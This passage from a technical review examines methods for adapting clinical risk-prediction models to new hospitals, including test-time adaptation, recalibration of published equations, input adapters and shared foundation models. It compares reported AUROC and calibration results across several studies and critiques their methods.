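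Researchers have run into similar problems with medical signals. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tried methods from other fields on models that interpret recordings of brain activity, and concluded that such recordings need their own methods. *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Li, Zhan and colleagues) reports that test-time training is often unreliable because low blood pressure is rare during surgery. Its method therefore adds episodes from other patients, which requires a store of their recordings. These results are only indirect evidence about models that use health records.

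### Changing the output probabilities

AdapTable, the method that Kim and colleagues designed for tabular data, changes only the model's predictions:

1. Before delivery, the developer trains a calibrator on the source records. The calibrator travels with the model, the source event rate and the average of each input.
2. At the target hospital, the program takes a batch of 64 patients and subtracts the source average from each of their values.
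3. From these differences and the model's predictions, the calibrator ranks the patients by how uncertain their predictions are.
4. For the most uncertain quarter, the program divides the log-odds by a fixed factor, which moves the risks towards 50%. For the most certain quarter, it multiplies the log-odds by the same factor.
5. It estimates the event rate from the batch's predictions and a running estimate from earlier batches.
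6. It corrects each risk for the estimated rate, and averages the corrected and uncorrected risks.

The factor depends on how common the event was at the source hospital. At an event rate of 10%, it is 1.69, which raises the risk for a patient in the most uncertain quarter from 20% to 31%.

The event-rate estimate can be far too high when events are rare. The program converts each prediction to what it would be if half of all patients had the event, then averages the results. Suppose 10% of patients have the event at both hospitals, and a well-calibrated model gives a tenth of patients a risk of 55% and the rest a risk of 5%. The converted risks are 92% and 32%, and their average is 38%, almost four times the true rate. The final risks are 71% and 14%, and their average is about twice the true rate. This example leaves out the fourth step and the running estimate, which has a weight of only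 10%. The EM method would have left the correct predictions unchanged.

Kim and colleagues tested AdapTable on six TableShift tasks. For hospital readmission, the target patients were those admitted through the emergency room. For death in intensive care, they were those insured by Medicare or Medicaid. Neither task involved a new hospital. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of events flagged and the share of non-events left unflagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

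| Model and method | Readmission | Death in intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, no adaptation | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| Neural network with TENT | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| Neural network with SAR | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| Neural network with AdapTable | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| CatBoost, no adaptation | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| CatBoost with AdapTable | 65.4% | 82.6% |

TENT and SAR made the network worse on both tasks. AdapTable improved it, but the adapted network was still much worse at predicting deaths in intensive care than CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, was without adaptation, so the choice of model mattered much more there than adaptation.

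AdapTable's gains may also come largely from the threshold. Balanced accuracy depends on how many patients the model flags, and a model that flags only patients with a predicted risk above 50% misses most rare events. On a third task, predicting high lead levels in children's blood, the unadapted network had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, and AdapTable raised it to 69.2%. Lowering the alert threshold might have done as much without adaptation, but the main comparison doesn't include this. It also omits AUROC, so readers can't tell whether the ranking of patients improved.

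### How AdaTTT works

Lu and Nemati's AdaTTT (adaptive test-time training) changes the weights of a model's encoder separately for each prediction. The model predicts every hour whether an intensive-care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. Its inputs include 50 vital signs and laboratory tests, as well as medications and long-term illnesses. Its first layer gives less weight to older measurements. One output uses the encoder's representation to predict ventilation, and another uses it to reconstruct the inputs.

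The self-supervised training first replaces some values in the record with random ones from the data, such as another patient's heart rate. The network then learns to recover the original values through two tasks. Reconstruction measures the average squared error over the whole record, while masked-feature modelling measures it only over the replaced values. The program minimises a weighted sum of the two errors.

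AdaTTT replaces the values that matter most for predicting ventilation more often than the others. The relevance of measurement j is

I_j = average of |(∂ŷ/∂x_j) · x_j|,

where ŷ is the predicted risk and x_j is the measurement. The program rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as masking probabilities. If three measurements have relevances of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, it masks them with probabilities of 1, 0.25 and 0. The network therefore practises on the measurements that its main prediction depends on.

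During training, the network also learns four prototypes. One part of the loss pulls each patient's representation towards a prototype, and another spreads the patients evenly among the four. At the target hospital, the program uses the prototypes to stop the encoder from adapting too closely to one patient's unusual or faulty measurements.

It does this with partial optimal transport. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another, here with the squared distance as the cost. Matching a single patient to all four prototypes would pull the representation in four directions, although the patient may resemble only one of them. The program therefore adds three copies of the representation with random noise, which can take up the other prototypes. The total loss at the target hospital is

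L = L_ssl + λ Σ γ_ij ‖z_i − p_j‖²,

where L_ssl is the loss from the two self-supervised tasks, z_i is the patient's representation or one of its copies, p_j is a prototype, γ_ij is how much of z_i the program matches to p_j, and λ sets the weight of the matching.

For each new prediction, the program takes five gradient steps on this loss, changing only the encoder's weights, and updates the masking probabilities at every step. It then predicts the risk and restores the encoder's original weights. Each step takes about 0.29 seconds, so adaptation takes about 1.5 seconds.

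### The error bound and its assumption

Lu and Nemati support the design with a bound on the prediction error. Let Y_m be the outcome, Y_s the answer to the self-supervised task, and Z the representation, all at the target hospital. The conditional entropy H(Y_m | Y_s) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the self-supervised answer is known. With p(e) as the error rate and h as the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the bound is

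h⁻¹(H(Y_m | Y_s)) ≤ p(e) ≤ ½ H(Y_m | Y_s).

The more the hidden measurements reveal about ventilation, the lower the upper limit on the error.

The bound relies on the Markov chain Y_s → Z → Y_m, in which the hidden measurements Y_s add no information about the outcome Y_m once the representation Z is known. Z is therefore at least as informative about the outcome as Y_s is, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, Lu and Nemati also assume an ideal case in which Z and Y_s are equally informative.

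The Markov assumption is doubtful at a new hospital. It requires the encoder to preserve all the information about the outcome that the hidden measurements contain, but people adapt an encoder because they suspect it represents the new patients badly.

The upper limit is also loose for rare events. At an event rate of 5.7%, the outcome has an entropy of 0.315 bits. If the hidden measurements carried no information about the outcome, the upper limit on the error would be 15.8%, but a model that always predicted "no event" would be wrong only 5.7% of the time. The hidden measurements would have to remove about 64% of this entropy to bring the limit down to 5.7%.

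In the bound, p(e) is the error of the best possible classifier for the representation. AdaTTT keeps the developer's trained classifier, which may fit the changed representation badly. The bound therefore supports choosing a closely related second task, but it can't show that five gradient steps will improve a prediction.

### What AdaTTT achieved

Lu and Nemati trained the model on 24,943 encounters from 2016 to 2023 at a hospital they call Site A and tested it on three groups. The table gives AUROCs.

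| Method | Site A, 2024 | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0.8401 | 0.8375 | 0.7528 |
| TENT | 0.8219 | 0.8306 | 0.7434 |
| SAR | 0.8430 | 0.8320 | 0.7572 |
| CoTTA | 0.8312 | 0.8381 | 0.7660 |
| T3A | 0.8250 | 0.8310 | 0.7610 |
| Four earlier test-time training methods | 0.8232–0.8255 | 0.8199–0.8362 | 0.7441–0.7645 |
| AdaTTT | 0.8502 | 0.8410 | 0.7717 |

AdaTTT had the highest AUROC in all three groups. Of the eight existing methods, seven did worse than no adaptation at Site A, seven at Site B, and three on MIMIC-IV (one of them by only 0.0001). A hospital like Site A or B that picked one of these eight without outcomes to check it would probably have made its model slightly worse.

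The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the existing methods. Lu and Nemati reset the weights after each patient for the methods that use gradient steps, but TENT normally carries its changes forward. Such methods may therefore perform differently over a long run without resets.

AdaTTT's gains in AUROC are modest. Site A is the training hospital in the first half of 2024, so the gain of 0.010 there doesn't measure transfer to a new hospital. Site B is a different hospital, but the unadapted model did almost as well there as at Site A, which left little to correct, and AdaTTT added 0.0035. The unadapted model did much worse only on MIMIC-IV, where AdaTTT added 0.019, about a fifth of the gap between MIMIC-IV and Site A. Part of that gap may exist because MIMIC-IV's patients are harder to rank.

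The reported standard errors come from 20 repeated runs on the same patients, so they measure only the effect of the program's random choices, not whether these gains would hold for other patients. Site A's test group had 104 events, so by a standard approximation, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 extends about 0.05 on either side. The difference between two methods tested on the same patients is estimated more precisely, but Lu and Nemati don't give an interval for it.

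Another problem is that the MIMIC-IV group may not represent the full dataset. Lu and Nemati describe its 2,069 encounters as a random sample of 35,534. In the full dataset, 15.4% of encounters had events, so the sample should contain about 319 encounters with events. It contains 244, or 11.8%, and a random draw would almost never produce so large a difference.

Lu and Nemati also report better calibration, based on a Brier score that fell from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A, from 0.089 to 0.085 at Site B, and from 0.111 to 0.106 on MIMIC-IV. These gains are smaller than the reported errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Predicting the overall event rate for every encounter would give lower scores, about 0.054 at Site A, 0.052 at Site B and 0.104 on MIMIC-IV. If the published scores are also per encounter, the adapted model's probabilities were less accurate than that constant prediction in all three groups,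 although it ranked patients well.

In further tests, the results depended on the choice of second task. AUROC was lower than with no adaptation in every group when the program masked measurements at random instead of by relevance (0.8245, 0.8260 and 0.7421), and also when it used the reconstruction task alone. A version without relevance-based masking that relied on matching patients to prototypes did better than no adaptation in every group (0.8454, 0.8384 and 0.7679). Filling in missing measurements is evidently not close enough to predicting ventilation to help by itself, and a developer who chose the wrong task would need outcome data to notice.

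### Resetting the model or keeping the changes

A program can restore the original weights after each patient or carry its changes forward to the next one. *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification via SQI-Gated Self-Training and Beat-Rhythm Consistency* (2026), which uses heart recordings, calls these independent and continual online adaptation, respectively. Resetting keeps earlier patients from affecting a prediction. Keeping the changes lets the program adapt to the hospital as a whole, but errors can also build up.

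Lu and Nemati tried the second approach with AdaTTT, taking one gradient step for each new data point and keeping each update. At Site B and on MIMIC-IV, the AUROC over all patients so far rose at first, to 0.803 on MIMIC-IV compared with 0.772 with resets, then gradually fell as more patients arrived. Lu and Nemati think noise from the many updates pulled the model away from what it had learned in training.

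The early rise may be partly chance, because an AUROC over the first few patients depends on very few events. The later fall is less likely to be chance, because it is based on more patients. A hospital would have needed outcomes to choose the best moment to stop adapting, and for this model they arrive at least a day late.

### TAMER and the two MIMIC datasets

*TAMER* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on for existing types of health-record network. The original network, called the backbone, turns each patient's record into a representation. The representation passes through an adaptation layer and then through several small "expert" networks, and the model combines the experts' outputs using weights that depend on the patient. The developer trains all the parts together.

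At the target site, the program sends a batch of patients through the backbone and measures how well the adaptation layer reproduces their representations. It adjusts this layer to reduce the error, then sends the patients through again to predict their risks. The backbone and the experts stay frozen. The program keeps the adjusted layer for the next batch, so the changes accumulate.

The results depended on the step size. The backbone was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, and the outcome was death in hospital.

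| Learning rate during use | AUPRC, MIMIC-III | AUPRC, MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 0.533 | 0.527 |
| 0.00001 | 0.546 | 0.563 |
| 0.0001 | 0.541 | 0.536 |
| 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.528 |
| 0.01 | 0.534 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The smallest steps did best, and some larger ones did worse than not updating the model. A hospital without local outcomes would have to trust the developer's choice of learning rate, even though the best rate may differ at a new site.

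It is also unclear how much the updates helped at the best learning rate. Zhu and colleagues write that the version scoring 0.527 on MIMIC-IV can be treated as the same as the network with experts but no adaptation layer, but another table lists an AUPRC of 0.559 for the network without the layer. The gain is therefore either 0.037 or 0.004, depending on the baseline. The smaller gain seems more believable, because the test group had about 11,400 patients, or about a dozen batches of 1,024, and so few steps at such a low learning rate can hardly have changed the layer.

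Zhu and colleagues tested transfer by training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV, and then the reverse. From MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV, the add-on improved both AUROC and AUPRC for all nine backbone types, with the GRU's AUROC rising from 0.819 to 0.843. In the other direction, eight of the nine improved. But these comparisons add the experts and the adaptation layer together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from updates at the target site.

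Zhu and colleagues describe this as a test across "different hospital systems", but both datasets come from the same Boston hospital. Without the add-on, the GRU trained on MIMIC-IV still had an AUROC of only 0.735 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.851 when trained on MIMIC-III. A drop that large within one hospital probably comes more from how measurements were recorded and processed in the two datasets than from the patients. Zhu and colleagues also used the multi-hospital eICU database, but they split it at random by outcome, so that experiment didn't test new hospitals either.

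### What works on a model as delivered

A hospital that has already bought a model can use only some of these methods.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit and code mapping | Inputs | A list of the expected variables and units |
| Quantile alignment | Inputs | Source quantiles |
| Record2Vec | Inputs | A predictor trained on text summaries |
| TENT, SAR | Normalisation statistics, scale and shift | A neural network with suitable normalisation layers |
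| SHOT, CoTTA | Encoder weights | Full access to a neural network |
| T3A | Final classifier | Access to a network's last layer and representations |
| AdapTable | Output probabilities | The source event rate, input averages and a calibrator trained on source records |
| AdaTTT | Encoder weights | A second task and prototypes from the original training |
| TAMER | One added layer | The layer and the experts from the original training |

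Only unit and code mapping works on nearly any model as delivered. Quantile alignment needs a small summary of the source data shipped with the model, though the developer could supply it later if it still has the source records. TENT, SAR, SHOT, CoTTA and T3A need no extra training by the developer, but they do need access to a neural network's internals. They would not work on the revised Epic Sepsis Model, which consists of decision trees, or on a closed service that returns only predictions.

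AdapTable also works with tree models, but the developer has to train its calibrator on the source records. For AdaTTT and TAMER, the developer must change the original training. The methods that need the least preparation did worst on health records. AdaTTT did best in Lu and Nemati's comparison, but hospitals can use it only if the developer planned for it.

### Whether access to the source records would help

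Source-free adaptation might do poorly because it lacks the source records. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested methods that have access to them. They used MIMIC-IV data available four hours after admission to intensive care to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The source patients were from 2008 to 2016 and the target patients from 2017 to 2019.

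The adaptation methods trained a network on the source patients' records and outcomes and on the records of 100 to 1,500 target patients, without their outcomes. They added a penalty for differences between the two groups. One method compared the means and covariances of the network's internal representations, another compared the distributions of its predictions, and a third trained a second network to tell the two groups apart and penalised the first network when the second succeeded.

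None of these methods reliably improved on ordinary training on the source patients. Some models scored slightly higher and others slightly lower. Adding more unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods, they tended to end up with penalties so small that they had little effect, and larger penalties did not help either.

A model trained on target patients with their outcomes had an AUROC up to 0.071 higher than the model trained on data from 2008 to 2016. Adapting with unlabelled patients did not close that gap, even with all the source records available.

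This change happened over time at one hospital, and inputs might differ more between hospitals, which would give these methods more to correct. Still, the result is evidence that missing source records don't explain the weak results of source-free methods. Much of the change may have been concept shift, which requires local outcomes to correct.

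## Experiments that use some local outcomes

A hospital that has outcomes for some of its own patients can measure and correct a model's errors, including those caused by concept shift, still without source records. Statisticians developed the simplest corrections for models that other hospitals had only as published equations. Newer methods use the outcomes to transform the input data or retrain part of a network.

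### Recalibrating a published equation

A hospital that has only a published equation can calculate past patients' predicted risks and use their actual outcomes to fit a and b in the recalibration formula, logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk), where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes three levels of updating. The lightest changes only the intercept a, which raises or lowers every prediction so that the average matches the observed event rate. The next also changes the slope b, which spreads the predictions out or draws them together. The heaviest refits the model, keeping only the original list of inputs, and is the only one that can improve the ranking of patients.

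A new intercept is typically not enough for a model developed on few patients, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. Such a model has usually learned some chance patterns, so its predictions are too extreme and need a slope below 1. In *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a stroke model that predicts independence after 100 days needed an intercept of a = 0.425 and a slope of b = 0.629, which change a predicted chance of 90% to 86% and one of 20% to 39%. A related model for survival at 100 days needed little more than a new intercept.

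Suppose a model's average predicted risk at a new hospital is 6%, but 9% of patients have the event. The intercept must rise by about logit(0.09) − logit(0.06) = −2.31 + 2.75 = 0.44, which multiplies every patient's odds by 1.55. If the hospital has outcomes for 333 patients, 30 of whom had the event, the standard error is about 1/√(333 × 0.09 × 0.91) = 0.19. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from 0.06 to 0.81. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% gets a corrected risk of 28%, but anything from 21% to 36% would be compatible with the data. (If predicted risks vary widely between patients, both the change and its standard error are somewhat larger.)

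Thirty events are thus enough to show that the model underestimates risk, but not to estimate precisely by how much. A smaller sample may contain no events at all, in which case the hospital can't fit an intercept. With 100 patients and an event rate of 3%, the chance of this is 5%. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study that recalibrates models on 100 or 500 local patients, counts such samples as failures.

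Each hospital needs its own correction. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports that one triage equation overestimated risk at two hospitals. New intercepts divided the predicted odds by 4.5 at the first and 3.7 at the second. The new intercept was sufficient at the second hospital, where the slope was already 1.00. At the first hospital, the slope was 0.72, and calibration was still poor on a statistical test after the intercept change.

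Borrowing an intercept from other hospitals may not work either. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* concerns infections in children with cancer. The researchers fitted a separate slope for each study but took the intercept from the pooled studies. The recalibrated model still predicted 1.44 times as many infections as occurred, although the 95% interval ran from 0.83 to 2.05.

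### Choosing how much to update

Refitting fits the local sample best, but with few patients it also fits that sample's chance patterns. Vergouwe and colleagues' closed testing procedure therefore refits the model only if the local outcomes give strong evidence for it. It uses likelihood ratio tests, which ask whether a more flexible model explains the outcomes better than its extra coefficients would by chance:

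1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the version that has only a new intercept. If the difference is not significant, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the version that has a new intercept and slope. If the difference is not significant, use that version. If it is significant, use the refitted model.

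Vergouwe and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless enough to leave alone. The developers had fitted it to 409 clinic patients, 20% of whom had such a cancer. In a screening programme, 49% of 278 men did. The first test was highly significant but the second was not (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected a new intercept. Refitting would have made the predictions too extreme, with an estimated slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if the researchers had used only the first 100 men.

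The prevalence correction, which uses only the two event rates, would have been too small in this example. It would have added about 1.4 to the log-odds, whereas the correction estimated from the outcomes was 2.58. A man's predicted chance of 10% would have risen to 30% instead of 59%.

In the second example, the prevalence correction would have made the predictions worse. Mortality within six months of a brain injury was 24% in the original trials and 34% in a European survey. The correction would have raised every patient's odds of death by at least 60%, but the original model's average prediction was already right because the survey patients' recorded data explained their higher risk. The calibration slope was off, at 1.25. The procedure selected refitting the model when it used all 822 patients, but with small samples it mostly selected recalibration or the original model.

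A test can be significant even when the gain is too small to be worthwhile. For a model of serious infection in feverish children, the procedure selected refitting, using data from 2,019 patients, and the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.77. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, makes a similar general recommendation to recalibrate the model when the two populations differ little and revise it when they differ more.

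A hospital should also test the updated model on patients it did not use for the update. For badly miscalibrated models, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends splitting the local patients at random, choosing and fitting the update on one half, and testing it on the other. Fitting on half the patients makes the estimates less precise, which is a problem when events are rare. In the example with 30 events, each half would have about 15, and the standard error of the intercept would rise from 0.19 to 0.27.

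### InputAdapter

Gotfrid and colleagues' InputAdapter changes the patients' data before a frozen model receives them. If f is the frozen model and g is the adapter, the program changes only g to minimise the average of

loss(y, f(g(x))),

where x is a target patient's data and y is the recorded outcome. The error signal passes back through f to g without changing f. Suppose patients with a lactate of 4 at the target hospital have the same risk as patients with a lactate of 3 had at the source. The adapter can learn to turn 4 into 3. Unlike recalibration, it can change the order of patients, because it can treat each measurement differently and take the others into account. Its outputs are no longer real measurements, so clinicians shouldn't read them as such.

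The adapter is a neural network. Its encoder processes the patient's time series, and its decoder produces the altered series. Fixed characteristics such as age and sex influence the result. One version of the adapter also combines the new patient's data with similar cases from its source memory.

Gotfrid and colleagues trained a recurrent network on MIMIC-IV and applied it to eICU and to HiRID in Bern. Without adaptation, its AUROC fell by 0.104 on eICU for sepsis, 0.059 for mortality and 0.041 for acute kidney injury. On HiRID, it fell by 0.100, 0.106 and 0.145 respectively. The table shows the adapter's results on eICU.

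| Task | AUROC, frozen model alone | AUROC, best of 15 other methods | AUROC, InputAdapter | Gain | Gain, source-free version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Mortality | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Kidney injury | 0.856 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.052 | 0.049 |

The source-free version did about as well except on mortality. Missing source records were therefore not much of a handicap once outcomes were available.

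InputAdapter trains on target labels. Gotfrid and colleagues' abstract says they designed it for cases where the weights are locked "but target labels are available". They compare it with TENT, SHOT, SAR and T3A, which receive no outcomes, so its lead over those methods doesn't show that reshaping the inputs works better. End-to-end fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it also uses local outcomes, though it changes the whole model. InputAdapter matched or beat it, which is impressive for a method that leaves the model unchanged, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.001 for sepsis.

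InputAdapter also beat a recurrent network trained at the target hospital on four of five tasks, at both sites. For kidney injury on HiRID, the adapter raised the AUROC by 0.075, to 0.017 above that of the local network, so the local network was 0.058 better than the frozen model. If the loss of 0.145 is relative to the model's score in Boston, as seems likely, using the local network would have recovered less than half of it. Other local models, such as gradient-boosted trees, might have performed better than the recurrent network.

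The poster and abstract don't report the number of labelled patients or any measure of calibration. eICU is large, so the adapter may have learned from far more outcomes than a new hospital would have. A hospital can't tell from these results whether 300 patients would be enough.

InputAdapter also needs more access than its motivation suggests. The closed scoring services that Gotfrid and colleagues mention don't supply the gradients that train the adapter, and neither do decision trees. There may be a way around this. When the team reused an adapter with two other types of frozen network, without retraining it, the adapter kept between 53% and 103% of its original gain. A developer might therefore train an adapter on a substitute network and use it with a closed product, though nobody has shown this for a commercial model. (Whether the adapter counts as a change to the medical device depends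 on the device rules.)

Inputs to a frozen model can also be adapted without any local outcomes. In *Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Need Updating the Encoder?*, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2026) adjust the frequencies in a sensor signal so that the model's internal representation of the signal moves towards source prototypes. On one transfer between machines with different operating conditions, this raised the F1 score, averaged over fault types, from 36% to 76%, while adapting the encoder reached 61%. The tests used machines, wearable sensors and boilers. The method also minimises entropy while rewarding varied predictions, which can harm predictions of rare clinical events.

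### AutoAdapt

Fine-tuning on a few dozen patients involves many choices, such as which pretrained network to start from and how many of its weights to change. If each choice is tested on the same few patients, the one that scores best can easily have done so by luck. *AutoAdapt* addresses this by combining several candidate models, which it calls recipes, and falling back on a default when the evidence is weak.

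A recipe specifies the pretrained network, which of its weights to update, how to sample and weight the local patients, and whether to use monitor waveforms, health-record variables or both. The recipes range from reusing a source classifier unchanged to updating 26.8 million weights. The program applies each recipe to part of the local group and tests the result on the rest, repeating this until every patient has been in a test set. It then weights the recipes by their test results, how closely their original task resembles the new one, and how different the two hospitals' data look.

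The fallback rule computes a reliability ρ between 0 and 1. This depends on the number of local patients with the event, how often the combination beats the default when the program resamples the patients, and whether its advantage survives the removal of any one patient with the event. The final prediction is

ρ × (combined prediction) + (1 − ρ) × (default prediction).

If ρ is 0.6 and the two predictions are 30% and 20%, the result is 26%. In a test with only one positive patient, the program always kept the default.

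The main *AutoAdapt* experiment adapted networks pretrained on MIMIC-III waveforms to ALOTT, an intensive care dataset from another hospital. Each task had 64 labelled patients, half of them with the event. The events came from bedside monitors and included abnormal heart rhythms and oxygenation crises, so the results are only partial evidence about models that use health records. Over six tasks, *AutoAdapt* had a mean AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.656 for LoraHub, the strongest alternative shown, and 0.655 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Over all 20 tasks, *AutoAdapt* had a mean of 0.686, compared with 0.652 for an earlier reference method. The gain may be somewhat optimistic because ALOTT was also the main dataset used to develop the method.

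The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much local outcomes help. LoraHub and AdaMerging both combine existing models, but LoraHub learns the weights from local outcomes, while AdaMerging learns them by minimising entropy, without using outcomes. AdaMerging's mean AUROC was 0.608, which was 0.048 lower than LoraHub's.

The results on MIMIC-IV are much harder to believe. With one to six positive patients per task, *AutoAdapt* reached a mean AUROC of 0.877 from waveforms alone, while the best alternative reached 0.585. In *Actionwave*, an overlapping research team (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of network on MIMIC-III waveforms from 8,535 patients. Their best combination of network and signal encoding had a mean AUROC of 0.615 over eight tasks, including mortality and kidney injury. The tasks in the two papers differ in detail, but 0.877 from so few positive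 patients is surprising in comparison.

*AutoAdapt*'s thresholds add to the doubt. The program needs at least four positive patients to fit anything new, and the mortality task had one or two. It could therefore only reuse a source classifier unchanged, yet its AUROC of 0.847 was 0.16 above the best alternative. The test groups for that task contained six or seven deaths. MIMIC-IV also served as a development dataset, and it shares some patients with MIMIC-III.

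*AutoAdapt* is also not strictly source-free. It measures how different two hospitals are by training a simple classifier to tell source patients from target patients by their internal representations. The measure is 2|A − ½|, where A is the classifier's AUROC, so it is 0 when the groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. This needs no outcomes, but it needs source patients' records or at least a representation of each patient, which may also be sensitive. A hospital could omit this measure and rely on the similarity between tasks, which was more strongly related to whether a specialised network transferred well (correlations of −0.43 for task distance and −0.24 for waveform distance).

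At an event rate of 5%, a hospital would have to check the outcomes of about 640 patients to assemble a group of 64 in which half had the event. A model fitted to that group will greatly overestimate risk on the ward until someone corrects it for the true event rate.

### A foundation model shared between hospitals

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested a public foundation model with 141 million weights, trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The team used it to predict eight outcomes, including death, a long stay and abnormal blood tests, for patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and in the MIMIC-IV dataset.

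The hospital can adapt such a model in two steps. It first continues the original training on its own records, which requires no labelled outcomes because the model is trained to predict the next code in the record. It then uses labelled outcomes to fit a logistic regression that turns the model's representation of a patient into a risk. The baseline was gradient-boosted trees trained on all the local data.

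| Model | AUROC, SickKids | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Calibration error, SickKids | Calibration error, MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local gradient-boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Shared model, weights frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Shared model after continued training | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Only the model with continued training had a significantly higher AUROC than the trees. Both versions of the shared model were significantly better calibrated. Unlabelled local records therefore helped here, unlike in most of the label-free experiments, but the hospital used them in bulk before deployment and then fitted a new final layer to real outcomes.

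After continued training, the shared model matched the trees' mean AUROC with only 128 labelled examples per task, fewer than 1% of those available. Half of the 128 had the event where possible. The true requirement is higher, because Guo and colleagues also used known outcomes from full-sized validation sets, with up to about 5,700 patients at SickKids and 6,600 in MIMIC-IV, to tune the final layer. Finding 64 events can also take a long time. Only 0.6% of the SickKids patients died, so at that rate a hospital would need about 11,000 patients to observe 64 deaths.

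Continued training also takes many records. It required 10% of the training records at SickKids and 40% in MIMIC-IV, or roughly 100,000 patients in each case, to come close to a foundation model trained from scratch on all local data. A small hospital may have to leave the shared model frozen.

Italian results with the same model are less favourable. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used it to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions in Pavia, with the weights frozen and a new predictor trained on local outcomes. This predictor explained 70.5% of the variation in (log) length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a model based on simple counts of local codes, so the American training added little with this many local outcomes. The count-based model did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology. The team could match 98%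 of diagnosis codes to the foundation model's vocabulary but only 36% of drug codes, so the foundation model received little information about treatment.

### Outcomes needed and effects

| Method | Local outcomes used | Weights changed | Effect on ranking | Effect on calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibration (a, or a and b) | A few hundred patients can give a rough intercept | None | None | Corrects the average, and with b the spread |
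| InputAdapter | Number not given | None in the model; trains a separate network | AUROC up by about 0.05 on eICU | Not reported |
| *AutoAdapt* | 64 patients per task, half with the event | From none to 26.8 million | Mean AUROC 0.045 above the best alternative | Not reported for the main experiment |
| Shared foundation model | 128 examples per task, plus the tuning set | A new final layer; the rest only if training continues | AUROC about 0.04 above local trees, using all outcomes and continued training | Error about 0.01 below local trees |

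The gains in ranking cannot be compared across studies because each study used a different baseline. Of the four methods, only recalibration can work on any product that returns a probability, including a closed service. The other three can improve the ranking, but their probabilities may still need recalibrating afterwards on patients not used in training.

### When a local model does better

Local training works better when the hospital has many events. In Guo and colleagues' study, the local trees had the best AUROC for long stays at both sites, which had 6,115 and 12,215 events. At SickKids, their AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.839 for the shared model after continued training. SickKids had only 92 cases of severe low sodium, and for that outcome the trees had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.957 for the shared model. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test group had perhaps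 14 of those cases, but it makes sense that the trees did worse with so few events to learn from.

Other experiments on intensive-care records fit this pattern. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports that its pretrained model, fine-tuned on 30% of the target data, beat models trained from scratch on all of it, except on eICU, which was much larger than the other datasets. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), pretraining improved mortality prediction for training sets of up to 10,000 samples. However, the model was pretrained on eICU and MIMIC-IV and then applied to MIMIC-III, which comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on all the target hospital's data came close to models trained only on that data, but did not beat them.

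Results depend on which outcome is predicted as well as on the number of events. *SLICES* (2026) moved pretrained networks between MIMIC-IV and eICU and fine-tuned them with target outcomes. For mortality, pretraining at the other site came within 0.010 AUPRC of pretraining at the target. For kidney injury, ordinary supervised training on the target did better than pretraining at either site. Models that recommend treatments may depend even more on local practice. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), training from scratch at the target worked best, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

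A hospital with enough outcomes to train a local model may still benefit from an imported one. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues predicted kidney injury at the University of Kansas Medical Center, starting with a tree model trained on patients from 2010 and 2011. For each later year, they continued training the old model on that year's patients, trained a second model from scratch, and combined the two predictions with a logistic regression. The combination did better than the new model alone, even though each year had more than 16,000 patients. The old and new patients came from the same hospital, so a model from another hospital might help less.

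## How adaptation can fail without being noticed

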